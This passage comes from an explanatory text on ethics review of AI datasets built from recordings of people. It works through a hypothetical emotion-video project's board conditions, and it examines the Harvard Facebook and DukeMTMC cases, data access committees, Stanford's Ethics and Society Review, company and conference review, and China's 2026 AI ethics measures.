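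The MRCT Center would have the board consider whether the use of AI is a reason to seek consent even when a project qualifies for a waiver. This is a useful way to keep boards from granting waivers out of habit, particularly if SACHRP was right to expect that they would grant most such waivers. Andrews and colleagues point out that a photographer's Creative Commons licence can release the copyright in a picture but does not replace the consent of the person whose face is in it.

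### The meeting and the decision

A plan passes if a majority of the members present vote for it. If six of the seven members attend, it needs four votes, so a tied plan fails.

A board can approve a plan, require changes or refuse it, and many boards postpone a decision when they lack information. In each case the board sends the result to the researchers and their institution in writing. If it refuses the plan, it must give reasons and let the researchers respond in person or in writing. The minutes must record the votes, the basis for any required changes, and a summary of disputed issues and how the board resolved them.

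Six members attend the meeting on the video project. Five vote to approve the plan with changes. One of the lay members votes against it because she doubts that anyone can meaningfully agree to uses that nobody has thought of yet. The board's letter sets these conditions:

1. Each volunteer chooses whether to release her face and voice, her face without sound, or only measurements of her facial movements. The fee is the same for all three. If she leaves the question blank, the partners release only the measurements.
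2. Within a week of filming, the partners send each volunteer her recording. She then has 60 days to withdraw it completely, and the partners release nothing until the last volunteer's deadline has passed. After release, they remove a recording from later versions on request and tell all users to delete the earlier copy.
3. Volunteers receive $40 for a session of up to an hour. They keep the full amount if they stop early, choose a restricted release or withdraw later.
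4. Only researchers who give their name, institution and purpose, and sign the licence, may download videos. The licence forbids them to identify anyone, train face-recognition systems, or assess employees, pupils or job applicants. Recordings with both face and voice stay on a university server, where approved users can run their programs.
5. Volunteers watch a sad film instead of recalling a bereavement. A named member of staff can stop any session and handles later complaints.
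6. The partners recruit at several places and not mainly at the job centre.
7. The partners report to the board every year on downloads, withdrawals and complaints, for as long as they distribute the videos.

Withdrawal can still be complete until the 60-day deadline, and seeing the film gives volunteers a reason to consider it. Anyone whom European law protects keeps the right to withdraw after the deadline. A determined user can still break the licence, but it gives the partners a record of who has the videos and grounds to act. These limits may prevent a capable independent researcher without an institution from getting the data, and some companies will refuse to run their programs on a university's server.

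The letter's only provision for the 50 labellers is a recommendation that the partners time a trial batch and set a rate that comes to at least the local minimum wage, counting time spent on instructions and rejected work. The committee does not make this a condition because the seven criteria protect human subjects, and the labellers probably aren't human subjects. The member who does crowdwork for a living may reasonably find this unsatisfactory. Andrews and colleagues would have an ethics review cover the recruitment and pay of everyone who contributes to a dataset, which is broader than the federal rule and better suited to this kind of work.

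Because the conditions are specific, the chair can check the revised documents without calling another meeting. If the board had told the partners to "reconsider privacy", it would have had to meet again to decide whether the new plan met the criteria.

### After approval

Approval covers only the plan that the board reviewed. The partners must get the board's agreement before making changes, such as adding teenagers or allowing open download, unless a change is immediately necessary to remove an apparent hazard. One experienced member can approve a minor amendment, such as a new recruitment poster, but not a change as significant as open download.

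If research needed review at a full meeting, the board must review it again at least once a year. This duty normally ends when only data analysis remains, and it doesn't usually apply to expedited projects. The partners might argue that they have reached the analysis stage once the filming and labelling are done, but strangers will start to download the videos at about that time. A board can continue its reviews for longer if it records why, and the seventh condition ensures that the reviews continue.

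The institution also needs written procedures for promptly reporting serious breaches of the rules and unexpected problems that put subjects or others at risk. If a user matched 30 of the faces to names and posted the list online, the partners would tell the board, and the report would go on to university officials, the funding agency and OHRP. The board may suspend or end its approval if the research has caused unexpected serious harm or the team has ignored the board's conditions, but it must state its reasons. It could halt filming and close the download page that day, but it could not recall the list.

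The board may also send someone to watch how the team obtains consent, which would be useful in a studio where volunteers sign just before they are paid. The institution has to keep the board's records for only three years after the research ends, whereas Sony allows itself to hold a person's data for up to 20 years. If a volunteer complains in year ten, the records of what the board required may no longer exist.

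### Several institutions, one dataset

When several US institutions take part in a federally supported project, they must generally rely on a single board for the part conducted in the US. The funding agency names the board, or the lead institution proposes one for the agency to accept. The agency can make an exception if a single board would not suit the project. Each institution remains responsible for protecting the people it records, and its officials can decline to take part. In the video project, the company would sign an agreement to rely on the university's board and could not take the plan to a more lenient one.

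*Ego4D* (2021) collected some 3,000 hours of video from cameras that people wore as they went about their lives. Facebook researchers organised the project with universities in several countries, and the teams obtained their own approvals. Indiana University's board approved the plan for 66 participants, who recorded about 103 hours, and the University of Minnesota's board approved one for 45 participants and about 313 hours.

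The Indiana team sent participants a copy of their footage within a few days and asked what they wanted blurred or removed. The team also checked all the video and blurred bystanders' faces, house numbers and licence plates. The Minnesota team inspected every second of its recordings for private material. Separate reviews can leave people in the same dataset with different protections, and someone who downloads it may not know which protections applied to whom. A single board could have given every US participant the chance to review their footage.

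Separate review has advantages too. A local board may know that a neighbourhood distrusts the university, or that a state has strict rules on recording conversations. The single-board rule does not apply outside the US, where an ethics committee may have legal duties that it can't hand to an American one. An international team can still agree on a minimum standard, such as letting everyone see their footage before release, and submit it to every committee. Each committee could then add to the standard but not lower it.

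Some teams seek no ethics approval. *EgoTools* (2026), a set of first-person videos of people using tools, discloses that its team sought no formal ethics review. It describes voluntary participation, consent to release, anonymisation and a privacy check. Several of these measures resemble what a board would have required, and the disclosure is more useful than silence. But the people who wanted the dataset also decided that its safeguards were sufficient, and no independent reviewer could refuse the plan.

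## What approval leaves uncovered: public release, reuse and group harm

If a drug trial harms people, it usually does so while it is running, when doctors can notice and stop it. But the people most likely to misuse a dataset of faces are strangers who download it later, perhaps for purposes nobody had thought of when the board met.

As Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2020) explain in *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, teams that work with very large datasets often look for patterns without a fixed hypothesis, so they cannot tell a board in advance what they will find. An insurer or employer might then use such a pattern to deny people insurance or jobs. Later users of the data often need no approval of their own. In Denmark, for example, researchers can reuse genomic data from the national biobank for a new project without asking an ethics committee.

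### Two datasets that boards approved

In 2008 a team of Harvard sociologists released data from the Facebook profiles of a whole class of college students, under the name "Tastes, Ties, and Time". The team used about 1,700 profiles to study how race and cultural tastes affect relationships, according to CSEP Library's *Ethics News* (2011). The researchers took steps to protect the students' privacy and did not name the college. According to the section on the study in sociologist Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, Harvard's IRB and Facebook had both reviewed and approved the procedures, but the students had not consented. Within days of the release, other researchers worked out that the college was Harvard.

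The privacy scholar Michael Zimmer was among those who identified the college behind the dataset, using the public codebook and the team's own remarks about the project. In *But the data is already public*, Zimmer (2010) argued that identifying the college put the students' privacy at risk. Although he identified only the college, anyone who knows it can look for the one student with a rare major and an unusual home state.

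The sociologists replied that everything they had collected was already available on Facebook. In a comment Zimmer quotes in *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era* (2015), they compared their work to sitting in a public square and taking notes. The comparison is weak, because the research assistants who downloaded the profiles were Harvard students. Facebook then let people show a profile only to others at their college, so the assistants may have seen pages that were closed to strangers. The sociologists also published their data as a dataset, which someone taking notes in a square doesn't usually do.

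In 2014, the computer scientist Carlo Tomasi and his colleagues filmed more than 2,000 people walking across Duke University's campus for the DukeMTMC dataset. They used eight cameras and collected over 14 hours of footage, according to *Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset*, a web page that drew attention to how others were using the dataset. Posters gave contact details for anyone who wanted their data deleted. The Duke Chronicle's *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) noted that Tomasi did not mention consent forms.

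The board had approved indoor recording, but the team filmed outdoors and released the data without protections. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, lists these as the two departures from the board's guidelines. A Duke spokesman called this a "significant deviation from the approved protocol" in a statement carried by the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. The public website closed on April 25, 2019.

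Tomasi said he "genuinely thought" he was following the guidelines. In *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), a letter to the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, he explained that he had wanted to study how objects move in video and had never worked on facial recognition. This may well be true, but it did not limit what others could do with the footage. The Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019) reported that two Chinese military academies had tested software on it. Researchers kept using the data after the website closed.

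The Harvard team apparently did what its board had approved, so the approval itself was at fault. The board could have asked an outsider to try to identify the college from the documentation, which might have taken an afternoon. At Duke, the approved plan might have been adequate, but the team did not follow it. A longer application form would not have prevented that, but a yearly check of the laboratory's website might have helped. News reports can obscure the difference between a flawed approval and a failure to follow an approved plan. For example, Nextgov's *You No Longer Own Your Face* (2019) reported that ethics boards had approved three campus surveillance datasets, at Duke, Stanford and Colorado Springs.

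### How far the long-range clause goes

A board may also believe that it isn't allowed to ask what a dataset will do to society, because of a sentence in section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule (eCFR). Under that sentence, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks for which it is responsible. The rule's only example is the effect of research on public policy. In *ESR*, a paper about a review panel at Stanford University, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) interpret the sentence as excluding harm to society and report that many IRBs decline to review such harm.

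The wording excludes only the long-range effects of applying knowledge. A video file is not knowledge. If a firm trains a face-recognition system on the volunteers' faces, the risk to them comes from the release of their recordings, so the board should consider it. Some effects of applying knowledge are also immediate. A paper reporting that people from one region often look contemptuous could embarrass them the week it appears.

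SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) supports a narrow reading. SACHRP found nothing in the regulations that forbids boards from considering people who are not subjects, and boards must already have procedures for reporting unexpected risks to "subjects or others". It also noted that the US government had made reparations to 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who were not subjects of the Tuskegee study but probably caught syphilis because of it.

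SACHRP's test is "causal proximity", meaning how directly a harm follows from the research. SACHRP gives the example of a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. The results could directly stigmatise the families, and the board should consider this harm because careful design and reporting could reduce it. A government might also use the results to justify surveillance of such families, but SACHRP leaves that harm out of the board's review because it depends on a chain of later decisions.

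Applied to the emotion videos, the two readings give these results:

| Possible effect | Broad reading of the exclusion | SACHRP's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague recognises a volunteer in tears | Board considers it | Board considers it |
| A paper makes people from one region look contemptuous | Excluded | Board may consider it |
| Employers reject applicants because of software trained on the videos | Excluded | Probably excluded |
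| A government bases border policy on the findings | Excluded | Excluded |

A board can reasonably be expected to foresee only harms that follow closely from the research, but this limit helps little with datasets, whose largest harms are often several steps away. SACHRP also advised boards to review risks to non-subjects only when those risks are more than minimal.

Seven months later, in its statement on AI, SACHRP expected most boards to adopt the broad reading anyway and ignore group harms from profiling or from reinforcing existing bias. It also objected that the rules treat benefits and harms differently. A consent form must describe benefits "to the subject or to others" but only risks to the subject, and the approval criteria have the same imbalance. The video partners may therefore cite the accidents that a detector of angry drivers might prevent as a benefit, while the board does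 not count the harm to calm drivers whom the detector wrongly reports to their employers.

One of SACHRP's examples of group harm involved the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona. Members gave blood to Arizona State University researchers in the early 1990s, many believing it was for diabetes research. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins, and the university reached a settlement with the tribe in 2010. Removing names from the samples would not have resolved the tribe's objection, because the findings were about the tribe.

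SACHRP recommended that HHS issue guidance on weighing benefits and harms to groups when it decides which AI projects to fund. It did not want to leave group harm to individual universities, because protection would then vary from place to place. A university can still act before such guidance exists. The exclusion limits what an IRB considers, so the university can ask another committee to consider group harm. It can also ask the IRB to review a project more than once.

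### Review that returns at each stage

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage review for medical AI proposed by Eto and colleagues. In the first stage, a team develops its algorithm on old records without names, and this work may not affect anyone's care. In the second, the system runs in "shadow mode", where it processes real patients' data but doctors do not act on the output, and the board requires tests for bias between groups. In the third, doctors may use the results, but the full board must first review the plan, including how a clinician can override the system and what would make the hospital switch it off. Each stage needs a new application or an amendment.

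A board could likewise approve a dataset in stages, starting with filming, then access for a few researchers on a university server, and only later a wider release. The partners would agree in advance on what would make them stop, such as one confirmed case of a user identifying a volunteer. By the time the board considered allowing downloads, its machine-learning member could have tried to identify people in the real recordings, and the partners would know who had asked for access and why.

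This remedy needs no new institution, but it relies on one team taking the project from the laboratory to the hospital ward. With a public dataset, other people carry out the later stages, and they have no reason to apply to the original board. Longo and colleagues call the framework an "emerging gold standard" but give no evidence of how well it works.

### Data access committees

A data access committee reviews applications to use an existing dataset and decides who may use it and on what terms. McKay, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and medical research databases*, argue that these committees should take on some of the ethical review that IRBs leave out. In the UK, the US, Australia and the Netherlands, research on medical records without names may need little or no ethics review, so the access committee may be the only body that sees the request.

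Such a committee typically checks who the applicant is, whether the proposed use fits the consent people gave, and how the applicant will store the data. Its members tend to know about data security and data-sharing rules. According to research that McKay and colleagues cite, many committees also restrict or flag politically or culturally controversial uses. McKay and colleagues propose adding independent ethicists and lay members. Patients can speak from experience of a health service, while other members of the public may be better able to judge what would benefit society as a whole.

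The committee also has to examine the applicant's research question, because secure data can still produce an unfair system. McKay and colleagues describe a US healthcare algorithm that used past spending to estimate how much care people needed. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm wrongly rated them as lower risk, an error that checks on passwords or names would not have found.

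Some access committees have only one or two members, perhaps the lead researcher and a postdoctoral colleague. These members may want the citations that come from sharing the data, or may want to keep the data from a rival. McKay and colleagues suggest that funders set up central committees for small groups, or that applicants obtain an independent review first. Larger committees can still misjudge harm to a group that no member knows well. McKay and colleagues argue convincingly that access committees are well placed to do this work, but they do not test whether the committees do it well. The remedy is also available only to teams that choose it before release, because a committee cannot control a file that anyone can download.

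### Licences and gated downloads

An access committee usually attaches conditions to its approval, and a licence makes them binding on the user. A gated download, like the one the board required for the emotion videos, makes people identify themselves and accept the licence before they receive the files.

A dataset's licence gives less control as the data spread. VentureBeat's *AI datasets are prone to mismanagement, study finds* describes an analysis of nearly 1,000 papers that cite DukeMTMC, two other image datasets, or datasets derived from them. The main concerns were derived datasets and models, and unclear licences. For example, someone might crop and relabel the pictures and post them elsewhere without the original terms. A trained model may contain no pictures, so people could dispute whether the licence applies to it.

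A licence can forbid redistribution and state that its limits cover trained models, but the distributor still has to discover a breach and pay for legal action. Companies often do not disclose their training data, so many breaches will go unnoticed. Restricting access to a dataset also does not protect details in its public documentation, and Zimmer identified Harvard from documentation that anyone could read. Keeping the recordings on a server gives the partners more control than a licence can, as long as they check what users export.

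### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) reviews projects much earlier, before researchers receive funding. Bernstein and colleagues created it in 2020 with a university institute that funds AI research. The institute does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review. Most AI research at Stanford does not go through an IRB, but researchers often need funding, so this requirement covers projects that an IRB would not.

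Applicants write a statement, usually a page or more, about possible harm to society, to groups in it and to the rest of the world. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the form also asks for principles that others in the field should follow and the design decisions that put those principles into practice. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) notes that researchers often skip the impact statements that conferences request, or write very little. Both are harder to do when a panel replies to the statement and can delay the grant.

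The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of an interdisciplinary faculty panel then read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and its chairs work with those researchers on ways to reduce the risks. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision. Researchers can also seek money elsewhere. Bernstein and colleagues give this as their answer to concerns about academic freedom, but it also means that the panel cannot stop a team that finds other funding.

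In its first year, the panel reviewed six large proposals and 35 small ones. It asked the teams behind all six large proposals and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every project. For 26 of the 35 small proposals, panelists raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. The researchers wrote most often about who was represented in their data, while the panelists' most common concern was harm to particular groups.

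Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. Fifty-eight percent said the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to submit again. However, 37 percent of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would submit again only if the funder required it. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a specific change to their project, and one of them had made privacy the main research question. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know the researchers' earlier attitudes and that a few had applied because of the review. The evaluation measured what researchers thought of the process and did not track whether their projects did less harm.

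One of the small projects, which resembles the emotion videos, aimed to measure stress at work. Its researchers recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, and the panel asked what safeguards they would build in to prevent this. They replied with ways to protect the study's own data, then promised to explain the privacy features of their design in every paper. The panel accepted this, although such explanations seem unlikely to deter an oppressive employer.

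By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, according to a letter from the panel's organisers to the National Science Foundation (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias was a risk in 80 percent of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. The letter does not compare these projects with projects that did not go through the ESR, but it describes a case in which the process seems to have worked. A team developing software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic realised, with the help of examples on the form, that someone could use it to design poisons. The researchers consulted policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel voluntarily for more advice.

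### Can a committee predict how people will use the data?

Some researchers doubt that a committee can judge uses that do not yet exist. One engineer interviewed by Bernstein's team thought a panel should stop research only for strong reasons, such as evidence that the research was harming people. Another argued that ethical concerns about the outcome of research could make that outcome even more important to investigate. A committee that refused every plan it could imagine going wrong would also refuse much useful work.

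Bernstein and colleagues accept that their panel will not be "an oracle", but a committee seldom needs to predict a particular event. In 2014, nobody at Duke could have been expected to predict that two Chinese military academies would take an interest in its footage of 2,000 people from eight cameras, but it was not hard to guess that the footage would interest someone who worked on surveillance. Panelists found new risks in 26 proposals, which suggests that outsiders notice possibilities that researchers miss, though nobody knows how many of those risks would have led to harm.

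Uncertainty is also a reason to release data slowly. The partners can relax the limits on a restricted dataset later, but they can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. An access committee has less need to predict how data will be used, because it judges specific requests. One drawback is that this caution can prevent useful research that nobody foresaw, since a student with a good idea may give up rather than wait two months for an answer. The restrictions seem reasonable for recordings of people crying, though they would be excessive for a dataset of furniture.

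### A hiring company asks for the videos

Suppose two years after the release, a software company asks for the emotion videos to build a program that scores job candidates for warmth and composure from recorded interviews. The licence forbids using the videos to assess job applicants, so the partners refuse. The company then offers them a large fee to change the licence.

The change would alter the approved plan, so the partners must ask the board first. The board can easily object on the volunteers' behalf, because they agreed to a release that excluded hiring. Job applicants are harder to protect, because the program can harm them only if the company builds it, an employer buys it, and a recruiter trusts the score. Under SACHRP's test, the board would probably not consider this harm, although the program might reject thousands of applicants and there are only 200 volunteers.

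A data access committee could consider the applicants directly. The partners might appoint the board's psychologist, its privacy engineer, a lay member and someone from an organisation that represents job seekers. Nobody who would benefit from the fee should vote. The psychologist could ask what a person's reaction to a sad film reveals about how well they would do a job. Using that reaction to judge applicants repeats the mistake of using past spending to measure medical need. The job seekers' representative might ask about people with facial paralysis, whose expressions the crowdworkers may have misread. The committee should refuse the request and publish its reasons so that the next company knows what to expect.

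The committee would have a harder decision if a university team asked to test whether hiring programs already on sale give some groups lower scores. The team would need the faces and voices, but it would not be assessing real applicants, and its results might protect them. The committee could let the team run the programs on the university's server and take away only the scores. If a program works only by sending recordings to the vendor's computers, the committee should not let the team use it on the videos.

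Staged review would have helped if the partners were still limiting access when the company applied, because the request would have been a good reason not to widen access. Before filming began, an ESR panel might have asked the partners how they would keep employers from misusing the videos, as the Stanford panel asked the stress researchers about their technology. But the panel would have had no power over the company unless the company wanted a grant from the funder.

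The company could also try to get the videos without asking. Approved researchers may download silent recordings of volunteers who agreed to release their faces in this form, and a researcher might pass the files on. The company would have signed no licence, so the partners' clearest claim would be against the researcher, if they could identify that person. Putting a different hidden mark in each copy before anyone downloads it would make the researcher easier to identify.

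## Review in companies, at conferences and by teams without a board

If the university withdraws from the video project before filming and the company continues with its own money, no federal rule requires the company to consult an ethics committee. The company may still want to, because volunteers may ask who checked the plan, and a conference may ask the same if the company submits a paper about the dataset.

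### Four routes to a review

The company could bring in another university and use its board, pay an independent board, register its own board, or form a small informal committee.

| Route | Main cost | Power to refuse | What the company can show afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's board | A real research partner, an agreement between the institutions, perhaps months of waiting | Firm over the partner's share of the work; over the company's share only by agreement | Approval from a board that the company does not run |
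| Paid independent board | A fee, typically thousands of dollars | Depends on the contract, and the company can try another board | An approval letter and a list of required changes |
| Registered board of its own | Finding and paying at least five members; registration is free | Whatever the company grants it | A registration number, a membership list and minutes |
| Informal committee | A few days of people's time | Usually advice only | Its own notes |

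A company gets the most credible approval from a university partner's board, but that board reviews work only if the university's own researchers take part in it. If they only receive results, the board may decide that it has nothing to review, as Cornell's did with the Facebook experiment.

An independent board is likely to be faster, though it has an interest in keeping its customers. An in-house board makes sense only for a company that regularly collects data from people.

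An informal committee is practical even for a team of four people, and it may catch the worst mistakes. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) recommends asking colleagues for comments because they may know better than a formal board what the newest models can do. But McKee intends this to supplement independent review, and colleagues may hesitate to tell a friend that her project should not go ahead.

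When work is privately funded, the company can ignore a refusal from any of these bodies unless it has committed itself to comply. It can do this, for example, by promising volunteers in the consent form that it will release nothing without the committee's approval. If it broke that promise, it would risk a lawsuit or a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices.

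### Company committees

Some large companies have permanent committees. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, names Microsoft Research's Ethics Review Program, established in 2013, and Google DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, established in 2019.

Microsoft's programme resembles a university board. In 2015 Anne Bowser and Janice Tsai described how Microsoft Research had created an ethics framework and an online system for submitting plans, with studies of web users in mind. The company has also registered a board with OHRP, and its researchers cite the registration number in their papers.

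DeepMind's committee has a broader task. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, wrote in 2022 that its members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, engineers and policy staff, and that they sometimes suggested changing or slowing a line of research. By 2024 the company's website described a Responsibility and Safety Council that judged projects against Google's AI principles. DeepMind has also had a separate committee for experiments on people. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, who ran economic games with online volunteers, described it in 2022 as an internal committee with outside academics as members. Volunteers in a video project would depend on this second kind of committee for protection, while job applicants whom a hiring program might score would depend on the first.

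Companies justify having their own committees partly by pointing to the faults of ordinary boards. McKee reports a common complaint that American IRBs have become too bureaucratic and care more about procedure than ethical substance, and presents the company committees and Stanford's ESR as responses to it. A company committee can include people who built the system under review, see unreleased models and contracts, and review product development that isn't labelled research. It can also consider long-range harm to society, which many IRBs believe they must leave out.

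McKee also warns that when companies study people, a task may serve the company's goals at the participants' expense. The company has far more money and legal knowledge than the participants, and a confidentiality agreement can make them afraid to report harm even if its terms allow them to. McKee therefore wants reviewers who have no part in the research and no financial stake in its results. An employee who owns shares in the company would struggle to meet that standard for any important project.

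In its July 2026 report on health research, WHO says one weakness of the present review system is that private companies may not submit their AI research. It also describes a large vendor of electronic health records that built a tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tested it on its own patient records. Independent researchers later found that the tool missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for nearly one in five hospital patients. The company disputed the finding, then released a revised version. The example supports outside testing more strongly than it supports review by ethics committees, since a university board without a statistician might also have missed the fault.

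Outside members are an obvious remedy, but their votes need to affect the company's decisions. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. In 2022 most of them voted against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. The company announced the drones anyway, and nine members publicly resigned. Axon then paused the project, so the board did have influence, but only through the resignations. A company committee is useful alongside independent review but can't adequately replace it, at least where the company would lose money by accepting the committee's refusal.

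### What conferences ask

To publish a dataset at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, a company's researchers must also complete a checklist. If the work involved human subjects, they must state whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether they told participants about those risks, and whether they obtained IRB approval or "an equivalent approval/review based on the requirements of your country or institution".

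NeurIPS accepts an equivalent review based on an institution's own requirements, so a company with no requirements can write some, follow them, and report an equivalent review. NeurIPS also tells authors to leave identifying information out of the first submission, including the name of the institution that reviewed the plan. This rightly keeps peer reviewers from knowing whose paper they are reading, but it means they may not know whether the approval came from a university board or from the authors' own managers. NeurIPS could keep authors anonymous and still ask how many people reviewed the plan, how many of them worked on the project or for the same employer, and whether they had the power to refuse it.

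The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences publish much of the research on language, asks whether an ethics review board approved the data collection or found it exempt. McKee notes that the ACL's checklist distinguishes "human annotators", such as crowdworkers, from human subjects. This distinction fits the view of Kaushik and colleagues that ordinary labellers are part of the workforce. McKee leans towards counting crowdworkers as participants, so that they get the same protection and oversight as other participants.

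*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that several conferences on networks and internet measurement require prior IRB approval for research on users or their data, and also reserve the right to judge the ethics themselves. They seldom reject a paper on these grounds. In 2015 one of them, SIGCOMM, received a study of internet censorship that had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world, without telling them, to test which websites they could reach. In some countries, a record of attempts to visit a banned site might put a person in danger. After long debate, the programme committee published the paper with a statement of the committee's ethical concerns at the top.

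The main weakness of a conference check is that it comes after the team has finished the work. The committee can reject the paper but can't prevent risks the work has already created. It may still limit the damage if the team has not yet released the data. At NeurIPS in 2020, which received more than 9,000 submissions, peer reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their discussion of the work's effects or removed problematic datasets.

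### How many papers report a review

Shmueli and colleagues found 703 papers that used crowdsourcing at three leading natural language processing conferences from 2015 to 2020. Kaushik and colleagues report that only 14 of these papers, about 2 percent, mentioned that an IRB had reviewed the work or found it exempt. They add that researchers in human-computer interaction commonly seek review before they collect data from annotators. In 2021 Santy, Rani and Choudhury searched the ACL's whole archive and also found few mentions of formal review.

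McKee provides newer figures for two general AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI. McKee used a language model to screen every paper, identify those that had collected original data from people (roughly 9 percent), and record which practices each one reported.

| What the paper reports | NeurIPS papers, 2021–2022 | AAAI papers, 2021–2023 | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
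| Participants' consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Payment of participants | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

These figures do not measure how many teams broke a rule. Many of the 703 crowdsourcing papers probably involved plain labelling, which may need no review, and a team may obtain approval without mentioning it. McKee calls the count exploratory and would like experts to check the model's readings. Still, a reader of an AAAI paper usually can't tell whether anyone reviewed the work. It is hard to believe that only 2.6 percent of studies sought consent, so poor reporting must account for much of that low figure.

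The NeurIPS checklist, which authors have had to complete since 2021, may partly explain the gap between the conferences. If so, a conference can change what authors report by asking them about it. It is harder to know whether asking also changes what they do. The comparison with the language papers is even rougher, because Shmueli and colleagues counted a different kind of paper, from earlier years.

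### Three reviewers for a robot dataset

Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used the word "equivalent" for a very small panel in *HABIT*. Their dataset contains 164 hours of recordings of a person and a two-armed robot sharing a workspace, for example to clean a shelf together. The people recorded, about ten in all, were full-time employees of the authors' institution, which had recruited and trained them to collect data. All six authors belong to a company, Config, and five also list KAIST, a South Korean university.

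Three people reviewed the plan before data collection began: the principal investigator who had submitted it, a senior leader from outside the data-collection team, and a data-security reviewer. They signed a record covering physical safety, discomfort, hygiene, exposure of identifiable data, coercion and data security. On the NeurIPS checklist, Song and colleagues answer "yes" and describe this review as an equivalent approval under their institution's requirements.

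The panel fell far short of qualifying as an IRB. It had three members where US rules require five, and Song and colleagues mention no outsider or lay person. A US board would also have had to exclude the principal investigator from the decision, which would have left only two reviewers. The senior leader was independent of the team but presumably not of the institution that wanted the dataset. The panel also lacked most of what Egele and colleagues advise, including a lawyer and someone to represent the people recorded. A data collector could have told the other members what it is like to wear a head-mounted camera for 45 minutes.

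The safeguards are better than the membership would suggest. Workers had an emergency-stop button, a safety briefing and 15 minutes' rest after every 45 minutes of work. The team recorded no sound. The consent form allowed release of identifiable video, but the team blurred every face anyway. It then checked whether blurring spoiled the data, which few teams that object to blurring have done as thoroughly. It retrained a robot-control model on the blurred recordings and tested it 20 times on each of six tasks. The success rates differed from the original ones by at most one trial per task.

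The panel seems to have been weaker on questions whose answers might be awkward for the employer. Song and colleagues guaranteed in writing that refusing to take part would not affect anyone's job or appraisal, and let workers complain to the senior leader. But the institution had hired these workers to collect data. An outside member might have asked what work a collector would do after refusing to be filmed, and whether anyone had ever refused. McKee raises coercion as a concern in studies of a company's own employees, especially when the investigators work there too.

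The licence lets anyone copy and redistribute the recordings, including for commercial purposes. Song and colleagues promise to remove a person's recordings from the copies they control within 14 business days of a request, but they acknowledge in the consent form that they can't recall copies others have downloaded. Blurring gives limited protection because the videos still show each person's build, clothing and movements, and there are only about ten candidates, all from one known employer. A former colleague could probably recognise most of them. An independent board might still have accepted the open licence, but it would have had no commercial reason to avoid discussing it.

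Song and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing who the reviewers were, which made these criticisms possible. They also offer the consent form and the review record on request. Readers have less to examine when a paper reports only "IRB approval".

Attimonelli, De Bellis and colleagues (2026) state in *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* that they obtained no formal IRB or equivalent approval for their annotation work, which they treated as minimal-risk internal research on public data. Nine annotators, all co-authors or collaborating researchers, checked 4,741 test questions for image-search software. Each question combined a photograph with a written change, such as a request for shorter sleeves, and the annotators judged whether it made sense.

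That decision looks right. The judgements are about the test questions, and the annotators were doing their own research. The team did measure how often pairs of annotators agreed, which is loosely information about them, but it used the results to assess the labels and left out the names. It answered "not applicable" to the checklist's question on approval. A survey that relied on such answers would record a review for *HABIT* and no need for one in the other paper. It would not show that the people in *HABIT* faced more risk and had nobody from outside to speak for them.

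### China's rules for AI ethics review

In China, a company in this position has less choice. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), the industry ministry and nine other government bodies adopted trial measures on AI ethics review on March 20, 2026, and published them in early April. The measures took effect immediately.

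The measures cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, health, public order, the environment or sustainable development, whoever funds it. Article 9 of the measures refers back to Article 4 of the general rules on science ethics, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), which requires an organisation working in AI to have an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. Other AI organisations may choose whether to have one. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes an unofficial English translation, describes the duty somewhat too broadly, as applying to all universities, research institutes and companies that develop AI. The general rules also require review of research that has human participants or uses personal information, so the video project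 would need a review even if the company had no committee.

A Chinese AI ethics committee needs at least seven members, five of whom must be present to review a plan. Article 10 of the country's AI ethics review regulations takes the minimum size from Article 7 of the general rules of 2023, listed in AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023). SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026), a briefing for European readers, gives the size as typically five, but that is the number Article 14 requires at a meeting.

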